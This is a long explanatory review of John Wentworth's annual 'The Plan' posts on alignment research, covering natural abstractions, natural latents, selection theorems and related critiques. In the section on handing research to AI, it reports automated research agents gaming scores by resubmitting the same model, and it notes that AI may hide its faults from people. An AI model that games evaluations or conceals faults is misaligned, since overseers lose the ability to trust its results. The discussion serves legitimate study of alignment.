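# "The Plan": John Wentworth's yearly posts on AI alignment research, 2021 to 2025

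## The five posts and their case for theory before engineering

"The Plan" is a series of posts about AI alignment on LessWrong, a web forum for discussing reasoning and artificial intelligence. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people want it to, even when it is more capable than they are. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, started the series in 2021 and has added a post near the end of every year since, explaining what he is working on, why, and how it is going. By the third post he had a regular collaborator, David Lorell, and the later posts describe their joint work.

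There are five posts so far:

- *The Plan* (December 2021) gives the original plan as a series of questions and answers.
- *The Plan − 2022 Update* (1 December 2022) reports on the first year and widens the choice of what an aligned AI should aim for.
- *The Plan − 2023 Version* (29 December 2023) restates the whole case from the beginning.
- *The Plan − 2024 Update* (31 December 2024) covers a failed attempt at a product and Wentworth's fading hope that the wider field would speed things up.
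- *The Plan − 2025 Update* (31 December 2025) sets out what the pair still do not understand about abstraction.

The 2023 post is the one to read, because Wentworth wrote a year later that it contains everything a reader needs to know about the current plan. He framed the 2024 and 2025 posts as updates to it. These three posts all appeared between 29 and 31 December, so a sixth post in the series would be due in the final days of 2026.

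### Two versions of the plan

The 2021 plan had four steps, but only the first two had any content. The first was to sort out "our fundamental confusions about agency", where agency is what bacteria, people, firms and some AI systems share to the extent that they model their surroundings and pursue goals. The second was ambitious value learning, which means building an AI that learns human values correctly and optimizes for them. The third was an ellipsis and the fourth was "profit!", a reference to an old internet joke about business plans with a missing step. All this had to happen before AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI at least as capable as people across most mental work) killed everyone.

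*The Plan − 2023 Version* keeps the joke but changes the steps. The aim is now to sort out the confusions about agency and abstraction well enough to make interpretability reliable. Interpretability means examining the inside of a trained neural network to find out what it represents and computes, and Wentworth wants a kind that keeps working when the network or its circumstances change. People would then look through the AI's own concepts for a good target and "retarget the search", which means finding the general problem-solving process inside the AI and writing the chosen goal into it.

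Abstraction was already Wentworth's main research topic in 2021, so the first step changed less than the wording suggests. The second half changed more, because people would now read the concepts an AI had already formed and point it at one of them, instead of teaching it human values from scratch. This depends on the idea of natural abstractions, which are summaries of parts of the world that a wide variety of minds would come to use as concepts. If an AI's concept of a tree or a person is close to the human one, people have some hope of finding it inside the AI.

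### Why iteration is not enough

Most engineers make progress by building something, testing it, and then building a better version. Wentworth's first premise is that this works only if the builder can tell whether the new version is closer to the goal. For example, a company that tests many variations of its website will not become profitable if it is measuring the wrong thing.

His second premise is that alignment is in that position. Researchers can invent proxy measures of how aligned a system is and improve systems by those measures. In *The Plan*, Wentworth doubts that this brings an aligned AGI any closer, just as extending the range of gliders brings an engineer no closer to the Moon.

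Wentworth says the measures are that bad because nobody yet knows which questions to ask, which approximations hold, what is safe to ignore, or how to divide the problem into parts. People who launch satellites, by contrast, know the main subproblems and the usual approximations, and they can expect that knowledge to hold for the next mission. He lists questions he thinks nobody can answer in a way that would generalize, such as whether an *E. coli* bacterium has a model of the world or a goal, what kind of mathematical object human values are, and what makes it true that one agent is trying to help another when the two have completely different pictures of the world. The last question matters most here, because someone who cannot say what helping is will have trouble measuring whether an AI is doing it.

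So, he concludes, approximately all the available gains come from becoming less confused. I.e. do the theory first.

This conclusion is much stronger than the premises support. A proxy that is useless for measuring alignment as a whole can still be a decent measure of one particular failure, and fixing that failure might be useful. How useful depends on how far such fixes carry over to untested situations, an empirical question on which Wentworth had little evidence in 2021.

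The 2023 post has a second argument, which I find harder to dismiss because it does not need the proxies to be worthless.

Most technology develops by iteration, so people will by default solve the alignment problems that iteration can solve. Anyone who wants to change the outcome has to work on the rest. Wentworth names several ways iteration can fail. An AI may hide its faults. It may improve so fast that people get only one attempt, and earlier, weaker systems are a poor guide to it. People may also fail to notice a problem, and then more iterations won't help much because they will probably keep missing it.

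The weak point is the phrase "by default". A company can know how to fix a problem and still ship without fixing it, because the fix takes staff and time. In that case, ordinary engineering on ordinary failures could matter quite a lot.

Wentworth also points out that successful engineering fields rely on a lot of theory. Mechanical engineers have Newtonian mechanics, electrical engineers have Maxwell's equations, and both can test parts in isolation and predict how the assembled thing will behave, so a new kind of bridge usually stands up the first time. To illustrate engineering without such theory, he imagines an engineer in 1600 who wants to build a mile-high tower as soon as possible. In his view, the engineer would get there faster by experimenting on materials and on how beams and columns carry loads, and putting up the tower near the end, than by building ever taller towers.

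Wentworth still sees a role for experiments. His example in 2021 is that failed attempts to build amplifiers gave people their first decent understanding of semiconductors. He wants engineering projects that expose a confusing concept, and the one he has in mind is a "thermometer of abstraction", a device that could measure which abstractions are present in a system and show them in a standard form. He expects most of the work of understanding to lie in the theory-practice gap, between a result that holds on paper and a method that works on real systems. He expects the gap to be hard to cross only the first few times, just as other solid-state devices came more easily after the first field-effect transistor worked.

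Day to day, though, Wentworth and Lorell spend most of their time on theory. They talk through how their mathematics would handle an awkward case, such as one rigid object simulated first as connected particles and then as a grid of cells that light up where the object is. When an idea looks workable, they code a toy version, which takes days. A commenter under the 2025 post compared this approach to the habit Francis Bacon criticized in the followers of Aristotle, who looked at a few examples and then jumped to a general theory. The concern is reasonable, since Wentworth and Lorell choose their own test cases.

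### What MIRI got wrong, according to Wentworth

In *The Plan* (2021), Wentworth responds to the objection that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had already worked on the theory of agents for years and made slow progress. He argues that MIRI had asked not quite the right questions. Its researchers primarily wanted to know how to build an AGI with certain good properties, such as values that stay stable when it rewrites itself, and treated understanding agents in general as secondary.

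His main example is tiling agents, which make copies of themselves so that the copies "tile" the environment. MIRI framed this as a problem about proof systems that prove things about their successors, which is not a natural way to study an organism such as a bacterium. Wentworth treats the same problem as a baseline model of evolution. A theorist starts with an agent that copies itself exactly, then adds mutation by letting the copies differ slightly, and studies what selection does to them. The advantage is that evolution has actually happened, so the theorist can check the model against it.

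Wentworth expects the general theory to be both easier to find and more useful, because biology, economics and machine learning all supply data about agents. He adds that people at MIRI differ a lot, and that MIRI was still the best organization at this sort of work.

MIRI has a point here. Whether an AI can keep its goals fixed while rewriting itself is a different question from how imperfect copiers evolve. Bacteria reproduce without any guarantee about what their descendants will be like, so a good model of evolution might leave the question about AI unanswered.

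### Robust bottlenecks

Wentworth has devoted years to a plan with an ellipsis in it, and his defence is that he is not trying to make the plan happen. In *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets*, a post from October 2022, he contrasts a teenager who wants to become a doctor with someone in 1940 who wants to build a solid-state amplifier. The teenager can follow known steps, but the inventor cannot, because nobody has built one before and the first assumptions will turn out wrong.

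The inventor can look for robust bottlenecks, subproblems that block many different routes to the goal. A subproblem that blocks every route someone has thought of is also more likely to block routes they haven't considered. Whatever the final design, it will help to build prototypes quickly from strange materials, to see the electric fields and charges inside them, and to work out which variables matter for reproducing an odd result. Wentworth thinks this approach might have led the inventor to discover that pure silicon and the surfaces between materials matter.

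Wentworth thinks that understanding abstraction is a bottleneck for several approaches to alignment. An interpretability researcher has to know which structures inside a network carry meaning. A theorist of tiling agents has to define what counts as a copy, which Wentworth estimates is about 80% of that problem. People's values concern things like trees and other people rather than quantum fields, so anyone specifying those values needs a way to connect a concept in someone's head to what it refers to in the world.

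Wentworth got a small test of this idea in 2022, when he stopped treating human values as the only target for early AGI and began to take others seriously, including corrigibility, an AI's disposition to let people correct it or shut it down. His daily research did not change. He takes this as a sign that he had picked a robust bottleneck, and notes that the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant had arrived at roughly the same problem from other directions.

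That second piece of evidence is better than the first, since a research topic that survives every change of plan may be robust, or its owner may just like it. But the sample of routes is not neutral. In the 2025 post, Wentworth calls abstraction the most robust bottleneck for plans that are "not-otherwise-doomed", and says the half-dozen popular ideas that don't seem to need it are all doomed. The case for abstraction therefore depends on how strong the case against those ideas is.

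Wentworth also objects to plans for what "we" should do, because most of the people included in that "we" will never do it. In his view, a real plan treats as controllable only the actions the planner can take unilaterally, and relies on other people only for things they would predictably do anyway. He can, for example, write a paper that might draw complex-systems researchers into the field, or train newcomers, as he did in 2022 in the MATS program for alignment researchers. If the field's fashions then shift, the big AI companies may well follow. He does not assume that any of those companies will become much better run than large organizations usually are.

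### The 18-to-24-month rule

Wentworth says that timelines, or estimates of how long it will be until AGI, hardly affect his strategy until they fall to around 18 to 24 months. While timelines are longer than that, he thinks even partial progress on the basics should be worth more than the same effort spent elsewhere. The 18 to 24 months are for slapping something together from the best understanding available. He expects this to take less than 12 months, and the rest is margin for overoptimism and a little iteration. He would like somebody to be working on the slapped-together version at any given time, in case time runs short.

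The rule requires someone to know when 18 to 24 months remain, but it gives no way to find out. In *The Plan − 2024 Update*, Wentworth's forecast for when AI could improve itself autonomously had split into two scenarios, one at about ten years and the other at two to three. On the shorter forecast, the time to switch would come by mid-2026 at the latest. Yet at the end of 2025 he and Lorell still planned to stay with foundations "until very late in the game", which is reasonable if they believe the longer forecast.

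### Handing the research to AI

The strongest challenge to Wentworth's plan is the proposal to let AI do the alignment research. If that works, AI will soon outpace two people working out a theory of concepts by hand.

Wentworth argues that when alignment research is outsourced to AI, the human customer is the bottleneck. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* he borrows a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some transparent. A better expert would help a little, but a client who understood lines would help much more. He thinks the usual training makes the problem worse because it reinforces whatever answers people rate highly, including ones that hide a problem from them. By 2025 he was describing the customer's difficulty as telling "slop from actual progress". Still, he wrote in 2024 that on the short timeline,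 any good outcome probably needs a lot of outsourcing.

So he claims that the judge is the weak point and that basic alignment research is the best way to improve it. Two results from August 2026 are relevant to these claims.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set teams of five AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's mistaken belief. Each agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour on one chip, receive a score on three to five benchmarks and try again, for up to 48 hours. A method that failed to improve any one of the benchmarks scored zero overall. The researchers hid a further benchmark from the agents.

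The top-scoring method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. The team also collected ideas for seven of the failures from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. That comparison favors the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. In a more informative comparison, 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 that chose their own direction.

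In another trial, Chen and colleagues had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the Opus model scored 65% on an automated behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

This counts against the strong claim of 2021. Iterating against proxies produced improvements that carried over to tests the agents had not optimized for. Human research ideas also turned out not to be what the agents lacked.

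But people had already done the client's part of the job by picking the failures and validating the benchmarks. They had to do this well, because the result did not generalize when agents optimized against a single benchmark. Chen and colleagues also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model to try for a lucky score. They could catch it because they had written down what counted as cheating. They acknowledge that agents have nothing to optimize against when a failure has no benchmark, and that the results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. Wentworth could accept every number and answer that iteration was always going to solve these problems, but he would then be defending a narrower claim about the failures nobody knows how to measure.

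For those, somebody has to judge research without a score. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether AI models can do this. They had a model write proposals for AI safety research, asked experienced researchers to rate them, and kept 92 pairs where the researchers were confident and the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the higher-rated proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol did little better than chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

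With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the ranking of models means little. Fable 5 also did better, at 69%, when the two proposals answered different questions. Still, these results show no sign that judgment comes automatically with general ability. *rTaste* (2026), a test on AI research in general, found something similar. Agents could propose worthwhile experiments, but there was no evidence that their favourite was better than the first one they wrote down.

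For now, that supports Wentworth's view that the judge is the weak point. The human judges were not very good either, which also supports him. Before they discussed the proposals, the researchers in *TASTE* agreed with one another only 53% of the time. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion, which may partly explain the poor judging.

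The evidence supports him less on how to improve the judge. Agreement rose from 53% to 68% after the researchers talked in pairs and Baig and colleagues set aside the ratings people were unsure of, which required no new theory of agency. These steps may not have made anyone more accurate, though, since the labels record which proposals researchers preferred, not which ones would have worked.

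## Natural abstraction and its mathematics

Wentworth's hope of finding human concepts inside an AI depends on the natural abstraction hypothesis. LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* page describes the hypothesis as a claim about the world combined with a claim about minds.

The claim about the world is that, for most systems, a summary of the information that matters far away takes far fewer numbers than a description of the whole system, and that these summaries are the objects and concepts people ordinarily use. A mouse fleeing a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is running, but can ignore how each hair moves.

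The claim about minds is that many kinds of mind will learn approximately the same summaries. This doesn't follow from the claim about the world. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a long review of Wentworth's work, gives the example of a spinning gear. One mind might track the gear's speed and its temperature, while another tracks only some weighted sum of the two. If minds were free to pick any such mixture, an AI's concepts could all be useful and still look alien to people.

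Hardly anyone disputes that the world allows good summaries, and Wentworth notes that science could not work the way it does otherwise. The evidence that minds converge is more mixed. In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have mostly picked out the concept before hearing the word. But babies and their parents have the same kind of brain, which makes this weak evidence about AI. Wentworth and Lorell also cite the human-interpretable concepts that researchers find in neural networks. As evidence against convergence, Chan and colleagues cite repeated training runs of one language model that generalized differently, and networks that learned different representations from the same data in the same order.

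### A box of gas

Wentworth's standard example is a gas in a closed box. Each collision between two molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities. If each collision multiplies it by ten, an observer who knows the velocities to thirty decimal places will have lost track of them after about thirty collisions. A molecule in ordinary air collides that many times in a few billionths of a second.

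Collisions between the gas molecules cannot change their total energy, their number or the volume of the box. In the 2025 post of *The Plan*, Wentworth argues that after a short time, these three quantities are all that helps anyone predict the gas. This is true for a person, an alien or a superintelligence, because none of them can know the starting conditions perfectly. They all therefore have a reason to think in terms of energy, or of temperature, which can be used in its place.

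The argument is convincing for a gas. It is harder to make for trees and people, because no law of physics conserves them. Wentworth's mathematics is an attempt to make the argument work under weaker conditions.

### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth's first general result comes from *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. It goes like this:

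1. Each player hears only the previous player's whisper, so the information about the original message can never increase along the line.
2. The amount of information cannot drop below zero, so it has to level off somewhere.
3. Once it has nearly leveled off, each whisper loses almost nothing. Whatever information remains is getting through almost perfectly.
4. Two neighboring messages can hold exactly the same information about the original only if some feature of one always equals some feature of the other. Wentworth calls this a deterministic constraint.

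In the game, that feature might be the length of the message, which players pass on fairly reliably even when they garble the words. In the physical world, the players could be layers of air between a hot toaster and a thermometer across the room, or the states of the gas at successive moments. Over a long enough distance or time, information is either conserved or lost.

The constraint may hold exactly only in the limit. Wentworth imagines cutting two pieces of string to match the length of a first one, throwing the first away, cutting two more to match each of those, and so on. Every cut adds a small random error, so no single string preserves the original length. But the average length changes less each round, because the new errors are spread over more strings and mostly cancel out. If a typical cut is off by a millimeter, the average after twenty rounds, with about a million strings,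 is still within about a millimeter of the original length.

A commenter on the post found the mathematics close to tautological, and the objection has some merit. Leon Lang's *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* shows that when no information is lost between two neighboring messages, a reasoner who sees either one will have the same beliefs about the original. Those beliefs can therefore serve as the conserved feature in step 4. This is true of any chain, but it provides no method for discovering that the feature is energy in one case and message length in another.

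The theorem narrows Wentworth's search to quantities that stay equal from one layer to the next. Finding them is difficult, but much easier than calculating how every detail of one region affects every detail of another.

### Natural latents

The Telephone Theorem is exact only at infinite distance, and applying it requires first arranging the world into a chain of layers. Natural latents, which Wentworth and Lorell introduced in December 2023, don't require an infinite system, a chain or a graph, and they allow for approximation.

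A latent is a variable that a mind uses in its model of the world without observing it directly, such as the temperature of a gas. Take two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and a latent Λ. Wentworth and Lorell call Λ a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Someone who knows Λ learns nothing more about one part by looking at the other.
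- **Redundancy:** each part alone nearly determines Λ, so H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε. Here H is entropy, the uncertainty about Λ that remains, measured in bits, and ε is a small permitted error.

Mediation can be approximate too. Its error is the number of bits the two parts still share once Λ is known.

Temperature meets both conditions for two well-separated chunks of a gas. Either chunk is enough to measure it, and once the temperature is known, examining one chunk adds practically no information about the molecules in the other.

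For example, if someone flips a coin of unknown bias 5,000 times, then another 5,000, each batch is enough to estimate the bias closely. If the chance of heads is really 0.6, each batch will contain about 3,000 heads, give or take 35, which gives the bias to within about 0.007 (the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 5,000). The information about the bias is redundant because the estimates from the two batches will typically differ by only about 0.01.

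The bias satisfies mediation because all the information that the two batches share is about the bias. Someone who knows nothing about the coin and sees 3,040 heads in the first batch should expect about 3,040 in the second, but someone who already knows that the bias is 0.6 should expect 3,000 whatever happened in the first batch.

The batches have to be large. A single flip says very little about the bias, so over single flips the redundancy condition fails badly.

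No finite number of flips determines the bias exactly. Rounding the bias helps, but it weakens mediation, because someone who knows only that the bias is between 0.55 and 0.65 can still use the first batch to work out where in that range it lies, and so predict the second batch better. The choice of how much precision to keep is a compromise between the two conditions.

Natural latents don't always exist. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only if X₁ and X₂ have some feature in common that always matches, and are independent once that feature is known. Most pairs of things in the world don't meet these conditions.

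### Translating between two minds

The main theorem about natural latents is that any variable that mediates between two parts must contain every variable that is redundant across them.

The exact version has a short proof. Suppose Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and suppose X₁ and X₂ each determine another variable, Λ′, on their own. Then Λ′ can be computed from either part, and the two results always agree. Given Λ, the two parts are independent, so the two results are too. Independent results can always agree only if just one value is possible, so Λ determines Λ′.

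In the approximate version, someone who knows Λ has an uncertainty about Λ′ of at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. Wentworth and Lorell calculate an example with two batches of 1,000 flips of the same coin, where every bias is equally likely beforehand. Their Λ′ is whether most of the first batch came up heads. Seeing the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this on average. By the theorem, someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority, compared with one bit for someone who knows nothing.

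Suppose two minds, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latents, and Bob's latent accounts for everything that connects X₁ and X₂. If Alice's latent is natural, the theorem guarantees that she could work out its value from Bob's. If Bob's latent is natural too, he could also work out its value from Alice's. Wentworth's plan needs roughly this guarantee, with a person as Alice and an AI as Bob.

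Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ trivially explains everything it shares with X₂, or he could use X₂. If Alice's latent has to be recoverable whatever Bob chooses, it must be recoverable from each part alone, which is the redundancy condition.

But the same proof shows that a Bob who memorizes the first batch flip by flip, and has never thought about bias, also satisfies the theorem. Alice can calculate the bias from his memory, but she won't find a concept of bias there. So the theorem guarantees only that the information is somewhere in Bob's model, and the hypothesis claims more than that about minds.

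Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that this leads to shared concepts. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, so a mind with limited room to store or pass on information should tend to use it. This tendency seems plausible to me, but they do not prove it.

The requirement that Alice and Bob make the same predictions also matters. A June 2024 post listed on LessWrong is titled *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*. This lack of robustness would be a problem if a person and an AI agreed about almost everything.

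### A mistake and a new proof

Wentworth and Lorell have also worked with a looser kind of natural latent, which they call stochastic. It requires only that, once you know one part, the other adds almost no information about the latent, not that each part determine the latent. The coin's exact bias comes much closer to meeting this condition, since the second batch adds only about half a bit of information about the bias once you know the first.

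In August 2025 they published *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, arguing that if a stochastic natural latent exists, so does a deterministic one with errors not much larger. This would be useful because stochastic latents are relatively easy to look for in data. They expected the result to underlie basically all their later work on natural latents.

Two months later, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found that one step of the proof was wrong. Lorell (2025) repaired that step in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* by measuring the errors differently, but was not sure the new measure was the right one. Gillen and Harwood kept looking for counterexamples to the original claim. In the small systems they tried, the total error of the best strict latent was never more than about 1.82 times that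 of the best stochastic one.

A new proof appeared on 11 August 2026. It covers the sum of the errors, not each error separately.

The translation theorem did not depend on the faulty step, because it uses the strict definition from the start. But the pair had meant to build on the result that contained the mistake, and outsiders found the mistake only because they were working through the proofs to learn them.

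### The critiques

Two detailed critiques of Wentworth's mathematics appeared in March 2023, nine months before natural latents.

Chan and colleagues wrote out a full proof of the Telephone Theorem and thought abstraction was well worth studying. Their main complaint was that the theorems did not support the hypothesis. None showed that different minds converge, that natural abstractions are separate concepts with gaps between them, or that the summaries are small. Wentworth had called the last claim "basically proven". In his reply, he admitted that he had been overexcited and that information can be perfectly conserved without being small.

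Nate Soares of MIRI was harsher. He had independently had much the same hope for a theory of abstraction, but after questioning Wentworth at length about the details, he found the technical ideas oversold. One theorem about redundant information worked only for an infinite collection of variables and gave no useful result for large finite ones. The world has only finitely many windows, so the theorem could not explain the concept of a window.

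Another episode supports Soares's criticism about overselling. Wentworth had hoped to show that once the natural abstractions are known, the remaining details follow a mathematically convenient family of distributions. He mentioned a proof in his 2022 update, but it was wrong. By the time Chan and colleagues wrote their review, Wentworth thought there was an 80% chance that the statement itself was false.

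Natural latents do answer the complaint about infinity, because the theorems apply to as few as two parts and the errors are explicit. They also answer a related objection from Chan and colleagues, that a gear's rotation matters to someone a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy. A theory of infinite distances would miss the rotation, but two patches of the gear are enough to make it a natural latent.

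They only partly answer the objection about the choice of variables. Chan and colleagues imagine two particles on a line that are always on the same side of zero. If a physicist describes the particles by their positions, the two variables share information, because either position shows which side both particles are on. But the physicist could instead use their center of mass and the distance between them, and then the shared information disappears. So what counts as a natural abstraction depends on how someone divides up the system.

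Wentworth replied that physics supplies a strongly preferred division, because things interact with their neighbors and nobody perceives scrambled combinations of far-apart places. The critics were not persuaded, since physicists routinely use centers of mass. The 2025 paper does not settle this, because it assumes that Alice and Bob can agree on some way to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂. That assumption might be mild for a person and an AI looking at the same scene.

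Chan and colleagues also objected that information theory ignores how hard information is to extract. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but somebody without the key can't read it. Similarly, Alice's concept could be a function of Bob's latent that nobody could compute in practice. Wentworth agreed completely with this objection, and natural latents don't resolve it. It may be the most serious gap for a plan that involves reading an AI's concepts.

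Wentworth and Lorell have made some progress on separating one concept from another. They look for components of a large summary that are natural over different physical parts of a system, which lets them split a description of a circuit into individual wires and transistors. They have no theorem yet showing that different minds will learn the same concepts. A later reviewer of Chan and colleagues' post suggested that such a theorem would need to account for which abstractions a mind can learn with limited data and computing power.

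One commenter on the 2025 post thought that natural latents lump together very different things, such as a particular rigid object and the general category "tree". Another said the pair understood some toy cases a bit better but believed they were close to a definitive theory of concepts. This commenter compared asking for the formula for good concepts to asking for the formula for a strong economy.

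Wentworth and Lorell could reply that a general theory is supposed to cover different cases with the same two conditions. For example, one can recover an object's shape from observations at different times, and the typical features of trees from different groups of trees. That is a fair reply to the complaint about lumping, but a weaker one to the complaint about toy cases, because people already had the concepts of temperature and bias before anyone applied the mathematics to them. A stronger test would be to run the method on a messy system and see whether it picks out the concepts people use there without being given them.

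A third objection concerns human values. The commenter who complained about lumping also suspects that concepts like love and humor depend on how human minds work, and so may not be natural for an AI. The mathematics doesn't rule this out, because the theorem applies only where a natural latent exists, and nobody has shown that one exists for love.

### What is still missing

Wentworth and Lorell call this line of work "territory-first" because it starts from the properties of physical systems, unlike the "mind-first" approach, which studies what trained networks have learned. By the end of 2025 they had moved their main effort from natural latents to finding the next piece of the theory. The 2025 post lists several problems that this piece might solve.

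One is representation, because natural latents help to identify what information needs to travel between parts of a system but not the form it should take. Wentworth wonders why people draw so many technical subjects as boxes joined by lines, from electronic circuits to dependency graphs, and whether this format is natural in some provable sense. A commenter suggested that people use it because they can't keep track of many interacting causes at once. Nobody draws a diagram of why methanol freezes at −98°C and not −96°C, for example, because it would need too many arrows. If that is right, the format's popularity has more to do with how people think than with how the systems are structured.

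The theory also lacks high-level laws. It might show that pressure, volume and temperature are the variables to use for a gas, but it would not produce the gas law that relates them. Wentworth wants general rules for the form of such laws and an efficient way to derive them from the low-level details.

The last problem is how to get from the summary back to the details. An example is using the temperature of a gas to generate a realistic arrangement of the molecules in one small region. The temperature captures everything that matters about distant molecules, but the molecules just outside the region also affect the ones inside it. A realistic arrangement of those neighboring molecules is therefore needed first, and Wentworth and Lorell do not know how to generate that either.

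## Selection theorems and redirecting an AI's search

Natural latents describe what there is to learn about the world. Wentworth also needs to know what training produces inside an AI, because his plan is for people to read the AI's concepts and change its goal. In 2021 he hoped to learn this from selection theorems, which are results about the internal structure that evolution, training or another selection process tends to produce.

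Wentworth set out the programme in *Selection Theorems*, a post from September 2021. He starts from the claim that nobody knows what kind of thing a goal is. Theorists usually treat a goal as a utility function, which assigns scores, but they disagree about what it should score. Some score the results of bets and others states of the whole world, while people seem to care about the objects in their own mental picture of the world. Wentworth wants to settle such questions by asking which kinds of goals and world models survive selection.

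How well an agent's way of representing the world works depends on its environment. *Understanding Selection Theorems*, an introduction to the topic, gives the example of an agent that stores the world as an array of pixels. This works well in Pac-Man, where the screen shows everything the player needs to know, but it would work badly for an animal whose predators can hide behind trees.

### One theorem and its assumptions

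Wentworth's main example is a family of results called coherence theorems. In a simple version, an agent doesn't know which of several possible worlds it is in, and each of its strategies earns a known score in each world. One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well in every world and better in at least one.

Suppose there are finitely many worlds and strategies, and the agent can pick between strategies at random. Then every undominated strategy maximizes p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ, where uᵢ is its score in world i and the p's are some positive weights that add up to one. The weights work like probabilities, so the agent acts as if it had beliefs about the world and maximized its expected score.

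For example, someone leaving the house might have these options:

| | Score if it rains | Score if it's sunny |
|---|---|---|
| Take an umbrella | 8 | 4 |
| Take a newspaper | 3 | 6 |
| Take nothing | 0 | 10 |

Flipping a coin between taking the umbrella and taking nothing earns 4 on average in the rain and 7 in the sun, so it dominates taking the newspaper. The newspaper is never the best choice, whatever the chance of rain, because it beats the umbrella only if that chance is below 2/7 and beats taking nothing only if it is above 4/7. A person who always takes the umbrella is acting as if the chance of rain is at least 3/7.

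To make this a selection theorem, one adds that evolution, markets or training will weed out dominated strategies.

But the theorem covers only behavior, so it gives an interpretability researcher nothing to look for inside a network. Someone who takes an umbrella out of habit, and has never thought about the weather, also satisfies the theorem.

The assumptions are also too strong. In the comments on Wentworth's post, a reviewer called DragonGod lists three: the agent's preferences never change, they don't depend on how it reached its current state, and it can compare any two options. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, adds that the argument needs something like money, which the agent doesn't value for its own sake. Wentworth agrees that the existing theorems have major problems. The argument also implies that evolution should have given people utility functions, but people don't have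 them.

Wentworth has a repair for agents with internal state, which he found after failing to apply coherence theorems to financial markets. Such an agent can have several utility functions, and it only needs to avoid strategies that are worse than an alternative by one of them and no better by any other. For example, a firm might have two owners who can each veto a trade. If the firm has a van, one owner blocks swapping it for a truck, and if it has a truck, the other blocks swapping it for a van. The firm has no single ranking of vans and trucks, but nobody can drain its money through a series of trades, because an owner would veto them.

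Wentworth thought newcomers could contribute quickly. He suggested, for example, starting from the fact that animals that stay in one place don't usually develop brains, and looking for a general theorem behind it. Linda Linsefors replied with a result she and colleagues had already proved about learning algorithms in settings where the payoff depends on how likely the algorithm was to choose each action. But a couple of years later, Thomas Kwa wrote that he hadn't seen much research on selection theorems since the post.

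### Why breadth matters

In *The Plan*, Wentworth expected the most important selection theorems to be about broad and robust optima. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, adjusts the network's parameters a little at a time to reduce its error. Like evolution, it tends to find broad optima, where many nearby parameter settings work about as well, and robust ones, which still work if the environment changes slightly.

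Wentworth thinks this should explain why trained and evolved systems are modular, generalize well, compress information and pursue goals. For example, a solution that leaves many parameters free takes less information to specify, and an animal whose digestion is fairly separate from its eyesight can adapt to new food without going blind. The link to goals is less obvious, and Wentworth doesn't explain it in the post. He says nobody has good formal versions of these arguments. He wants proofs because a curve fitted to measurements of modularity in existing networks would probably fail on a very different network.

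A model with two parameters shows how much breadth can matter. The parameters, a and b, can be anywhere in a unit square centered on the origin. If the model's error is a² + b², the settings with error below 0.0001 form a circle of radius 0.01, with area about 0.0003. If the error is a² alone, b can be anything, and the settings below the same threshold form a strip with area 0.02, so a random guess is about 64 times as likely to land in the strip as in the circle.

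The strip's advantage grows as the error limit gets stricter. If the error must be below 0.000001, the circle's area shrinks by a factor of 100 and the strip's by only 10, so the strip is about 640 times as large as the circle.

### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory measures this kind of breadth with a number called the learning coefficient, λ. For a small error ε, the volume of good settings is roughly proportional to ε^λ. In the example, λ is 1 for the circle and ½ for the strip. In an ordinary model, λ is half the number of parameters, so the strip counts as having one parameter, although it nominally has two.

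Neural networks have many less tidy cases. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the right output is always zero. Its error is proportional to (ab)², which is zero whenever a or b is zero, so the perfect settings form a cross. The region where (ab)² is below 0.0001 has an area of about 0.17, more than eight times that of the strip. Here λ is again ½, but the area also depends on an extra factor that changes slowly with ε.

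Classical statistics usually assumes that only one setting of the parameters gives the best predictions and that the error rises around it like the sides of a bowl. In AXRP's podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), Murfet explains that many major theorems in statistics rely on these two conditions, which neural networks don't meet and singular learning theory doesn't require.

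The learning coefficient, λ, also predicts how well a model handles new data, at least for an idealized learner. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, points to a theorem by Sumio Watanabe, who developed the theory. If a learner weighs every possible setting by how well it fits n training examples, its expected error on new data approaches λ/n. After 1,000 examples, the error would be about 0.001 for the circle and 0.0005 for the strip.

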